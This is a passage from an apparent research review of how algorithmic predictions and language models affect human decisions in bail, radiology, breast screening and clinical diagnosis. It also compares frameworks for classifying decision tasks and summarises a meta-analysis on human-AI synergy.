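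Most importantly, the workers only made predictions. They didn't have to decide how much risk would justify jailing someone, and their accuracy could be scored without considering how harmful a mistake would be. This kind of experiment can show how a score changes people's estimates of risk. To learn how it changes release decisions, researchers would at least have to ask participants to make those decisions, and even then the decisions wouldn't send anyone to jail.

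### Margin, beliefs and stakes

Bail has no single performance margin, so anyone who places it on a scale of margins would have to specify the machine, the court and the outcome. In New York, the machine had a small advantage over judges, if the assumptions about jailed defendants hold. In Dane County, it is unclear whether the machine did better or worse than judges on new crimes in general when both errors count equally. New York's machine is a complex model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while Dane County's is a simple points system.

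Much less is known about judges' prior beliefs, because none of these court studies reports what judges thought of the score, or of their own skill, before they saw it. In Virginia judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time, and in Travis County the effect faded within weeks. Judges may have trusted the scores at first and then changed their minds, or they may equally have gone back to old habits once the policy was no longer new. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations without asking judges about their beliefs at the start and again later.

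The stakes for judges affect how much they rely on algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra reliance did not noticeably reduce it.

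A recommendation may also change what a judge risks by releasing someone. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. The economist Albright estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows the machine's advice to release someone gets less of the blame if that person commits a crime. If so, a recommendation can change the effect of a prediction by protecting the judge, even though the harm of an unnecessary night in jail stays the same for the defendant.

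## What happens when doctors get machine help with diagnosis?

Machine help has had different effects on different kinds of diagnosis. Predictions about chest X-rays did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the machine was better than most of them. Swedish breast screening found more cancers when a machine sorted the images and marked suspicious areas. Doctors working from written cases gained almost nothing from a language model in a 2024 trial, but gained 7 to 12 percentage points in studies from 2025 and 2026.

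Medical diagnosis includes several different tasks. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray estimates how likely each finding on a fixed list is. Someone reading mammograms for a screening program looks for one disease, which very few of the women have, and decides whom to call back for more tests. A doctor given a written case has to think of the possible diseases before choosing between them.

### Predictions for chest X-rays

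In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with a machine's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, none of which the machine used. For each possible finding, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight radiologists read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the predictions, so the researchers could see how a prediction changed a radiologist's view of the same case.

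No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the ground truth. One of their measures was the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a patient who has the finding than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The machine scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of radiologist and machine would have scored 0.88, so synergy was possible.

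Seeing the machine's predictions brought radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the machine's, but on average no closer to the specialists' answer. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the machine lacked.

Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. The predictions helped radiologists when the machine was confident that a finding was absent, and made them less accurate when it was uncertain. Extra information shouldn't make people less accurate on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray.

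### How double counting works

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. An X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The radiologist multiplies the odds by six, which gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of disease. The machine's estimate is based on the same shadow and is also 40%.

If the machine has detected only the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence counts the shadow twice and multiplies the odds by six again, which raises them to 36 to 9, or an 80% chance.

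Agarwal and colleagues describe both mistakes with one equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the machine's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the machine's prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. For someone who makes no mistakes, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and they count the machine's evidence only to the extent that it adds to what they have already seen. The version that best fitted the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and it counted the machine's evidence in full, as if they hadn't seen the X-ray. With those weights, the radiologist in the example goes from 40% to about 53%. The low weight on the prediction reduces the error from double counting but doesn't remove it.

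Double counting can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist looks at another X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the machine gives 30%. Both estimates come from the same image, so the machine's lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs. But 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise their estimate instead. In the data, when the machine's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the two predictions correctly would have lowered them.

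Underweighting alone can't explain this, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, double counting led in the wrong direction, and the predictions made those assessments less accurate.

The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, and it assumes that the probabilities radiologists gave without help reflect what they saw in the image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics experiment, also found that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

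If the explanation is right, the overlap between the machine's information and the person's is important, but the performance margin doesn't measure it. Moehring concludes in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker machine could help more if it used information the person hadn't seen.

Another response is to divide the cases between radiologists and the machine. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists used the predictions, most cases should go either to the machine alone or to a radiologist without the predictions, depending on how certain the machine's prediction is. The split also depends on how harmful it is to miss a disease.

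Radiologists may also use a machine differently once they know it better. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a machine that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the machine flagged, but only 12% by the second year. This doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, and patient deaths did not change. But their reliance on the machine for the same task changed a lot within two years, so an experiment with new users may not predict what experienced users will do.

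### Breast screening in Sweden

Two breast radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. In the MASAI trial, researchers tested a different arrangement by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, a machine gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the machine.

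*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

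| | With the machine | Two radiologists, no machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial was designed to show that the machine would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. It did not show that the machine lowered them, because a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

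The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Because researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. With so small a fall in interval cancers, most of the extra ones found would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

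The results of MASAI and the chest X-ray experiment are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists read better with a prediction, while MASAI compared two ways of organizing a screening program. MASAI's good result could come from the sorting, the marks on the images, or both. The published results don't include a score for the machine alone, so they can't show whether there was synergy. The sorting resembles the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, except that in MASAI a radiologist still read every image.

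### Language models and written cases

In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors, although GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

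Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the same cases to 70 other doctors, with the same scoring, but changed how the doctors worked with the model. They customized GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Doctors pasted the whole case into the model, so the help depended less on knowing what to ask. Some doctors consulted the model from the start, while others answered on their own first and then asked it for a second opinion.

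Doctors scored 75% on their own, 85% when the model answered before them and 82% when it answered after them. The model alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly better than either group of doctors who had its help. Unaided doctors scored about the same as in 2024, so the new way of working is a likely reason for the larger gain, although the doctors and the model's set-up also differed. If so, a framework would need to describe both the task and how people and machines work together on it.

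In the transcripts, the doctor's answer also appeared to influence the model's second opinion, even though the researchers had told the model to analyze each case independently first. A doctor could then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation, which would be another form of double counting because the agreement partly reflects the doctor's own answer.

Dermatologists showed a similar gain in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw an answer with sources from an assistant built on Meta's Llama 4 model and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant's accuracy across these decisions, calculated from the paper's counts, was 87.5%. Some of the physicians' gain may come from a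 second look at the question, since the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without help.

Doctors were more willing to accept the assistant's advice, good or bad, when a source seemed to support it. When the doctor was wrong and the assistant was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the assistant, and in 23 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and doctors may have been more inclined to see support for answers they already found plausible.

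These three studies give scores for the doctor alone, the model alone and the doctor with the model:

| Set-up | Doctor alone | Model alone | Doctor with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, GPT-4, doctors use it as they like | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| 2025, customized GPT-4, model first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| 2025, customized GPT-4, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| 2026, Llama 4 with sources | 71% | 88% | 83% |

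Doctors with the model never scored higher than the model alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found the same with a newer model in an April 2026 study, which they added to *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They asked 101 general physicians to write treatment and testing plans for the kind of case they refer to specialists. Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but those plans still scored below the ones many AI systems wrote alone.

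Doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model. The doctors and the model therefore made different mistakes, and synergy was achievable.

People who know less about a problem may have more to gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students, who chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. In one case, none of the students working without a model chose the right diagnosis. But experienced doctors can also gain a lot if the cases are unfamiliar. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians improved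 from 59% to 83% and less senior ones from 42% to 69%.

### How fast is the margin moving?

Between 2024 and 2026, the performance margin in these studies went from 18 points to 12 and then to 17. These shifts aren't a trend, because the questions, doctors and models also changed. The doctors' gain from machine help clearly grew, from 2 points to between 7 and 12.

Giving different models the same questions is a better way to measure how their lead over physicians changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* reports that physicians averaged 72.5% on a Polish cardiology exam, while ChatGPT-4 scored 77.5% and ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2%. The newer model increased the lead by only 1.7 points.

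The difference between models was much larger when Chanda and colleagues wrote open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training data ended. On 437 of these questions, Llama 4 scored 51% and GPT-5 scored 77%, although both models came out in 2025. No doctors answered the questions, but whatever their score, GPT-5's margin over them would have been 26 points higher than Llama 4's. Reports of a margin should therefore give the model and the date, or the margin will soon mislead readers.

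Doctors can also be more accurate than models. In *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging*, a small pilot study, doctors and language models judged from scans how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The doctors were right 58% to 61% of the time and the models 34% to 48%. Models have improved considerably since GPT-5, so this gap may already have closed.

### How the choice of ground truth changes the margin

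The margin also depends on what researchers count as the right answer. The same radiologists and the same machine can have a different margin depending on whether that answer comes from a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a panel of experts.

Suppose 100 women in a screening program have breast cancer. Radiologists find 70 of these cancers at screening, and biopsies confirm them. The other 30, about the usual share, appear later as interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a machine gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. If the highest score counts as a detection, the machine finds about 65 of the 70 and 13 of the 30.

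Now suppose a panel looks back at the 30 interval cancers and decides that 10 were visible on the original mammogram, and that the machine had flagged 8 of those. (These last two numbers are invented.)

| Ground truth | Cancers counted | Radiologists found | Machine found | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after screening | 70 | 70 (100%) | 65 (93%) | −7 points |
| Biopsy or later diagnosis | 100 | 70 (70%) | 78 (78%) | +8 points |
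| Biopsy, or visible according to the panel | 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 73 (91.3%) | +4 points |

The margin changes sign even though neither the radiologists nor the machine did anything differently. The example covers only missed cancers, but a real comparison would also have to count false alarms.

Each ground truth has its own bias. Women usually get a biopsy because a radiologist called them back, so a comparison based only on biopsies can't reveal cancers that the radiologists missed. The same selective labels problem arises with defendants whom judges keep in jail.

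Later diagnoses reveal more of the missed cancers, but judging a reader by them can be unfair. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening, and others don't show up on a mammogram at all. To account for this, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and sort them by whether they showed no visible sign of cancer, minimal signs, or a cancer the original readers had missed.

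A panel can judge every case, but its judgments are only opinions. Suppose the five specialists in the chest X-ray experiment gave a finding probabilities of 90%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%. The average is 52%, so the finding counts as present, even though three of the five thought it was probably absent. Agarwal and colleagues' main results held when they tried several other ways of setting the ground truth. But these also relied on radiologists' opinions, so they couldn't reveal a mistake that most radiologists make.

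How machines compare with radiologists also depends on where the human scores come from. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which machines outscored radiologists who read mammograms for a study, by 0.87 to 0.81 on the same scale as the chest X-ray scores. The machines did only about as well as radiologists had done in real screening programs, possibly because those radiologists' decisions helped determine which cancers doctors found.

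Scoring written cases relies even more on opinion. In the trials by Goh and Everett, only the final diagnosis had a fixed right answer, and physicians scored the rest of the reasoning by judgment. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate every action a doctor might take, then used language models to grade the plans against those ratings. The models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The grading was therefore consistent, but a doctor who correctly disagreed with the panel would still have lost points.

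## Which classifications of decision tasks have been proposed?

Researchers have classified decision tasks by risk, complexity, how human and machine judgment differ, and whether people can learn from experience. Most of these schemes describe tasks but don't predict results. All of them classify detecting fake hotel reviews and detecting false plans almost identically, yet seeing a machine's answer made people much more accurate on the reviews and almost no more accurate on the plans.

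### Four dimensions from a survey

Lai and colleagues published their survey online in 2021 and in a conference's proceedings in 2023. They searched major conferences from 2018 to 2021, followed up references, and found more than 130 papers. After discussion, they kept just over 80, though the abstract says over 100. One researcher recorded each study's task, AI assistance and measures, and the group then merged similar entries until everyone agreed.

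Sorting the tasks by field put deception detection under "Others", alongside guessing a person's weight from a photograph. Even researchers studying the same task sometimes asked participants different questions. In experiments on reoffending, some participants predicted whether a person would be rearrested within two years, while others estimated a probability in steps of 10 points or chose among four possible outcomes of release on bail. Lai and colleagues concluded that a task's field is of little use in predicting whether a result will generalize, and proposed classifying tasks along four dimensions instead.

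They use "risk" to mean a task's stakes, including its effects on society. They rate most tasks in law, medicine, finance and education as high-risk, and most leisure and invented tasks as low-risk. Required expertise is the training a task requires. It usually rises with risk, so comparing high-risk and low-risk tasks will often also mean comparing the work of experts and non-experts.

A task is subjective if it has no right answer. Whether a borrower repays a loan is objective, but whether a song recommendation is good depends on the listener. Accuracy is a suitable measure only for objective tasks.

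Their last dimension is where the right answer comes from, a distinction that later work has treated formally. In an emulation task, the right answer comes from human judgment, so human performance is the upper limit, whereas in a discovery task it comes from outside human judgment, so a machine may find patterns that people miss. Lai and colleagues class detecting deception and predicting reoffending as discovery. Medicine includes both kinds, since deciding whether a heart rate is abnormal by an existing standard is emulation and finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan is discovery.

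Researchers can judge all four dimensions before an experiment, but the categories are too broad to separate some important tasks. Bail decisions and cancer diagnosis are both high-risk, expert, objective discovery tasks, so the scheme can't explain why a result might hold for one but not the other, which was one of the questions Lai and colleagues wanted a framework to answer.

They do make one rough prediction, that people are less likely to benefit from a machine in emulation tasks. The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues gives it little support. The only one of their three tasks that showed synergy, on weak evidence, was naming birds in photographs, which is arguably an emulation task.

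Lai and colleagues also found that researchers often choose a task because data for it already exist. Two popular datasets on reoffending led to many studies of that task, while hiring got little attention, despite public concern, because few datasets were available. Most studies used high-risk tasks that call for expertise, but experts seldom took part. This hasn't changed much: *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow a machine's advice in the right cases, and 20 of those studies used novices.

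Lai and colleagues end their survey's discussion of tasks by calling for frameworks. They offer the four dimensions as a starting point and ask researchers to justify their choice of task and to publish the task's characteristics with every new dataset.

### Counting what a person has to process

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, proposed comparing tasks by their complexity. They reviewed 127 articles from 2019 to 2022 and cite only three that considered complexity when designing the task. Their own measure adapts a theory by the management researcher Robert Wood and consists of three counts:

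- Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information, or cues, that a person has to process.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the cues or steps can change along the way.

Suppose a participant has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The profile gives seven cues: race, gender, age, number of earlier offenses, name of the charge, seriousness of the charge and days in custody. The machine's prediction is an eighth cue. The participant makes a first guess, looks at the prediction and makes a final decision. The task has eight cues, three steps and no changes along the way, so its complexity is (8, 3, 0).

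These counts are easy to make before an experiment, but they depend heavily on how researchers present the task. Each case counts as a separate step, so two of the diagnosis studies have six cues each, but one has 1 step and the other has 240. Explanations count as cues, so the same defendant's profile had between 12 and 14 cues depending on the kind of machine help. Dynamic complexity was 120 when people could change the values in the profile and see how the prediction responded, because seven features can form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, counting each feature alone, and the original seven are subtracted. It was zero with every other kind of help.

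The counts also don't reflect how hard a cue is to interpret. A whole hotel review can count as one cue, while a defendant's age and gender count as two. Adding the machine's label, its stated accuracy and a set of highlighted words brings the review task to four cues. Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to convert stakes into cues or steps, and that identifying cues is partly subjective.

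Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju later tested whether complexity affects results. In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), 258 people planned trips that took as little time and money as possible. Each person planned three trips, choosing a route alone and then again after seeing a machine's suggestion, which was wrong for one trip in three. The trips involved 4, 8 or 12 features, such as traffic and weather. Some people got exact values for a trip they would take immediately, while others got ranges and probabilities for a trip two weeks away.

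Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, gives the results in full:

| Condition | Final accuracy | Accuracy when the person first disagreed with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 features | 79% | 61% |
| 8 features | 58% | 40% |
| 12 features | 61% | 50% |
| Exact information | 72% | 56% |
| Uncertain information | 60% | 45% |

People switched to the machine's suggestion more often on complex trips, but their accuracy fell and they did not report trusting the machine more. On trips with 12 features, people with uncertain information made better use of the advice than people with exact information. The researchers had expected people to use the machine worst when a trip was both complex and uncertain.

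Complexity clearly mattered here, but perhaps only because it changed the performance margin. The machine's accuracy stayed at 67% while the trips became harder for people to plan, so its advantage over them probably grew. To test whether complexity matters on its own, researchers would have to adjust the machine's accuracy to keep the margin constant as the number of features rose. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) extended the trip-planning work to groups of people deciding together.

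### How human and machine judgment differ

Complexity describes only what the person has to do. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) instead examines how the person and the machine differ in four parts of a decision, since those differences make synergy possible.

A person and a machine may define the same task differently. A banker may want to keep a good relationship with a client, while the machine predicts only whether the client will default. The machine may also predict a substitute for what people care about. One hospital tool used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients.

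The inputs can differ too. A judge talks to the defendant, and a doctor sees the patient, while a machine may have learned from far more cases than either. People rely more on ideas about cause and effect to process those inputs, and machines rely more on statistical patterns. The outputs also differ. A machine usually gives the same answer to the same case, while people often don't. But people may have more options, such as calling someone for more information before deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse.

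Applying this to a task means asking, for each of the four parts, what the human has that the AI lacks, and the reverse. In the hotel review experiment, people and the AI read the same text, so people had no private information about the case. Rastogi and colleagues criticize experiments that remove such information and then find no synergy.

They illustrate the importance of inputs with a simulation. The right answer was the sum of ten equally important, unrelated facts plus some random noise, and the simulated person and machine each saw only some of the facts. The best combination blended their two judgments on each case when they had few facts in common, but came closer to assigning each case to one or the other when they shared most of the facts.

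Averaging a person's answer with a machine's helps less when the two see mostly the same facts. Suppose the outcome is the sum of ten independent facts plus noise, each with a variance of 1. If the person sees five of the facts and the machine sees the other five, either alone has an average squared error of 5 + 1 = 6. Averaging their answers gives all ten facts half weight, and the error falls to 10 × ¼ + 1 = 3.5. Now suppose they share eight facts and each sees one more. Either alone has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the average has an error of 2 × ¼ + 1 = 1.5. The gain from averaging shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5.

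This predicts what is possible rather than what people will do, because the simulation finds the best possible combination. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had useful private information but still combined it badly with the machine's. The taxonomy also has no scale, so two researchers could list the same differences and disagree about which task offers more room for synergy. It covers only decisions that depend entirely on a prediction. Rastogi and colleagues include pretrial decisions among these, but a bail judge also has to decide how much risk justifies jail.

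### Choosing a role for the machine

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) classifies tasks by risk and complexity to decide what the machine should do. Risk is low, intermediate or high, and complexity is low, moderate or high, which gives nine combinations. Complexity means ambiguity and mental effort, not the number of cues.

For simple, low-risk tasks, such as approving routine requests for time off, they recommend letting the machine act alone. For tasks in the middle, such as inspecting infrastructure, the machine should assist a person. For complex, high-risk tasks, such as medical diagnosis, the person should lead while the machine acts as a critic, checking for mistakes and presenting arguments for other answers. They also say that people's preferences can override the scheme, since a patient may want a human doctor even if a machine is as accurate.

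On diagnosis, Afroogh and colleagues cite a study by Dai and Singh that uses "risk" in a different sense from theirs. Dai and Singh found that a machine works best as a second opinion for high-risk patients and as a first filter for low-risk ones. But they sorted patients by individual risk, while Afroogh and colleagues define risk as the harm a mistake could do. By that definition, diagnosing a dangerous disease is high-risk even for a patient who is unlikely to have it. Afroogh and colleagues also claim that leaving the machine out is never justified, yet they cite Dai and Singh's finding that doing so is sometimes best for patients at intermediate risk.

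Unlike most of the other schemes, this one includes advice that researchers could test by trying different roles on the same task. Everett and colleagues' trial provides no evidence that a second opinion works better than letting the model answer first, though in both cases the model also commented on its disagreements with the doctor. Afroogh and colleagues say that others still need to validate the framework in particular fields.

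### Can people learn the task from experience?

Psychologists faced a similar puzzle decades ago, when some studies found experts were very skilled and others found they were not. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributed the conflict to differences in the experts' tasks. Researchers who studied thinking had mostly chosen experts in unchanging subjects such as physics, while those who studied decisions had mostly chosen experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists.

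Shanteau listed task features that favor expertise. Experts tend to do well when problems are predictable and repetitive, when they concern things rather than behavior, and when the material stays the same while the expert studies it. It also helps if experts get feedback, can break the problem into parts, and can check their judgment against an objective analysis. Experts tend to do badly under the opposite conditions.

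The psychologist Robin Hogarth classified environments by the feedback they give. A "kind" environment gives people accurate and reliable feedback, while in a "wicked" one the feedback is missing or biased. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, as described in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). A meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information, and soon sees whether the forecast was right. However, Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

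Bail is a wicked environment because judges never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A judge can have deep legal expertise and still have little chance to become good at predicting defendants' behavior. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, argue for assessing experts on their specific tasks instead of by general characteristics.

Researchers can find out before an experiment what feedback people normally get. Shanteau's list is harder to apply, because most tasks have some favorable features and some unfavorable ones, and the list doesn't show how to weigh them. Both schemes predict how good people will be without help, which is one of the two parts of the performance margin, but not how good the machine will be or how people will use its advice.

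### Where bail, diagnosis and deception fit

Italics in the table below mark placements that were made in the work proposing the scheme or that follow directly from its examples. The other placements come from applying the schemes' definitions to the evidence on the three tasks.

| Scheme | Bail | Medical diagnosis | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues: risk | *High* | *High* | Low for a participant, higher for a hotel |
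| Lai and colleagues: expertise | *High* | *High* | Low |
| Lai and colleagues: subjectivity | *Objective* as a prediction, partly subjective as a decision | *Objective* | *Objective* |
| Lai and colleagues: emulation or discovery | *Discovery* | *Discovery* for cancer on a scan, emulation if experts' opinion is the ground truth | *Discovery* |
| Salimzadeh and colleagues: number of cues | *8 to 11, with one study at 132* | *6 or 7* | *4 or 6* |
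| Rastogi and colleagues: main difference | *The judge meets the defendant* and has other goals | *The doctor sees the patient* | Same text, but the machine has studied labeled examples |
| Afroogh and colleagues: risk, complexity and role | High, high, critic | *High, high, critic* | Low, low, machine alone |
| Hogarth: feedback | Wicked | Kind or wicked, depending on follow-up | Wicked for most readers |
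| Shanteau: conditions for expertise | Mostly unfavorable | Mixed | Mostly unfavorable |

The cue counts for bail come from experiments in which people predicted reoffending from a written profile. The study with 132 cues also covered loans and showed people elaborate charts. Nobody has counted the cues in a real hearing, where a judge has more information than a written profile.

The schemes differ most clearly on complexity. Diagnosis involves fewer cues than predicting reoffending, but Afroogh and colleagues put it in their most complex category. An X-ray may count as a single cue even if it takes years of training to read. Anyone who reports that machine help works badly on "complex" tasks therefore has to say what they mean by the word.

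The classifications also group tasks differently. Lai and colleagues class bail decisions and detecting deceptive hotel reviews as discovery tasks, which they consider usually harder for people. Weather forecasting is also a discovery task, but Hogarth would expect forecasters to become good at it. Rastogi and colleagues would separate bail from the hotel reviews because the judge, unlike the person reading the reviews, has information that the machine lacks.

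Diagnosis can't be classified without more detail. Reading a chest X-ray is an emulation task if the ground truth is a panel's opinion, but a discovery task if the ground truth is whether cancer appears within two years. A doctor who sees the same patients again may get good feedback, while one who never learns what happened to them gets almost none. A doctor working from a written case, as in the language model trials, can't see the patient, so the difference that Rastogi and colleagues emphasize disappears.

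For bail, the main missing detail is who decides and what they decide, because a judge in court and an online worker predicting from a profile would fall in different places in most of the schemes. Judging reviews may also carry higher stakes outside an experiment, for example when a website's decision to remove a review affects a hotel's income.

### Does description have to come first?

Even with these details, the schemes do little to explain the difference between fake reviews and false plans. In both experiments, ordinary people with no special training read short texts to detect lies, with little at stake. The wider performance margin on the reviews may be part of the reason, but none of the schemes includes the margin as a dimension. Lai and colleagues noted that people may rely more on a machine when a task is hard for them, so results may not hold where people are better than the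 machine, but they left this out of their four dimensions.

One defense of these schemes is that researchers have to describe how a new task resembles earlier ones before they can predict results on it or test those predictions. Lai and colleagues call identifying the characteristics of tasks a "first step" toward meaningful comparisons, and Salimzadeh and colleagues make a similar point about complexity. If every study reported the risk, the participants' expertise, the source of the ground truth and the information the human and the AI each had, later researchers could check which of these are related to the results. This would take very little effort and would be useful even if most of the dimensions did not matter.

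But a scheme that only describes tasks gives researchers no reason to add or drop a dimension. None of these schemes ruled out either of the two deception results, so neither result requires a change to any of them. A larger scheme, such as the 24 dimensions of *The Task Space*, has the same problem unless researchers commit to predictions before they see the results.

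## How much does the gap between human and machine performance explain?

The best predictor researchers have found of how much people gain from a machine's help is which of the two does better alone. It is still a poor guide to any single task, because two tasks with the same gap between human and machine performance can have opposite results. The outcome also depends on how often people and the machine get the same cases wrong, and on whether people follow the machine in the right cases.

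### The pooled results

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that reported scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, which left 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many of the experiments tested several kinds of help, so they produced 370 results.

The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary) and corrected for small samples. If people with a machine average 70%, the machine alone averages 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

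The same 5 points would give a *g* of only −0.25 if the standard deviation were 20 points. The standard deviation also depends on the length of the test. The score of someone who is right 70% of the time will vary by about 12 points through luck on a test of 15 images, but by only 2 points on a test of 500, and the meta-analysis includes tests of both lengths. Two results with the same *g* can therefore differ a lot in percentage points.

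| | Results | Synergy (compared with the better of the two alone) | Augmentation (compared with the person alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The 95% confidence intervals for synergy are −0.71 to −0.37 where the machine was better and 0.28 to 0.65 where the person was better, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Several factors that researchers have studied much more, such as explanations and statements of the machine's confidence, had no significant effect on synergy.

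Synergy also varied with the number of possible answers, averaging −0.53 on tasks with two answers and 0.11 on tasks with several categories. Vaccaro and colleagues tested one factor at a time, so they can't tell how much this overlaps with the effect of whether the human or the machine performs better alone.

They also estimated that 97.7% of the variation between the synergy results does not come from sampling error. This percentage, called *I*², can be high even when the differences are small, if the experiments are precise enough. The variance of the true effects is a better measure of how far apart they are. It was estimated at 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the true effects typically differ from their average by about as much as the two groups' averages differ from each other.

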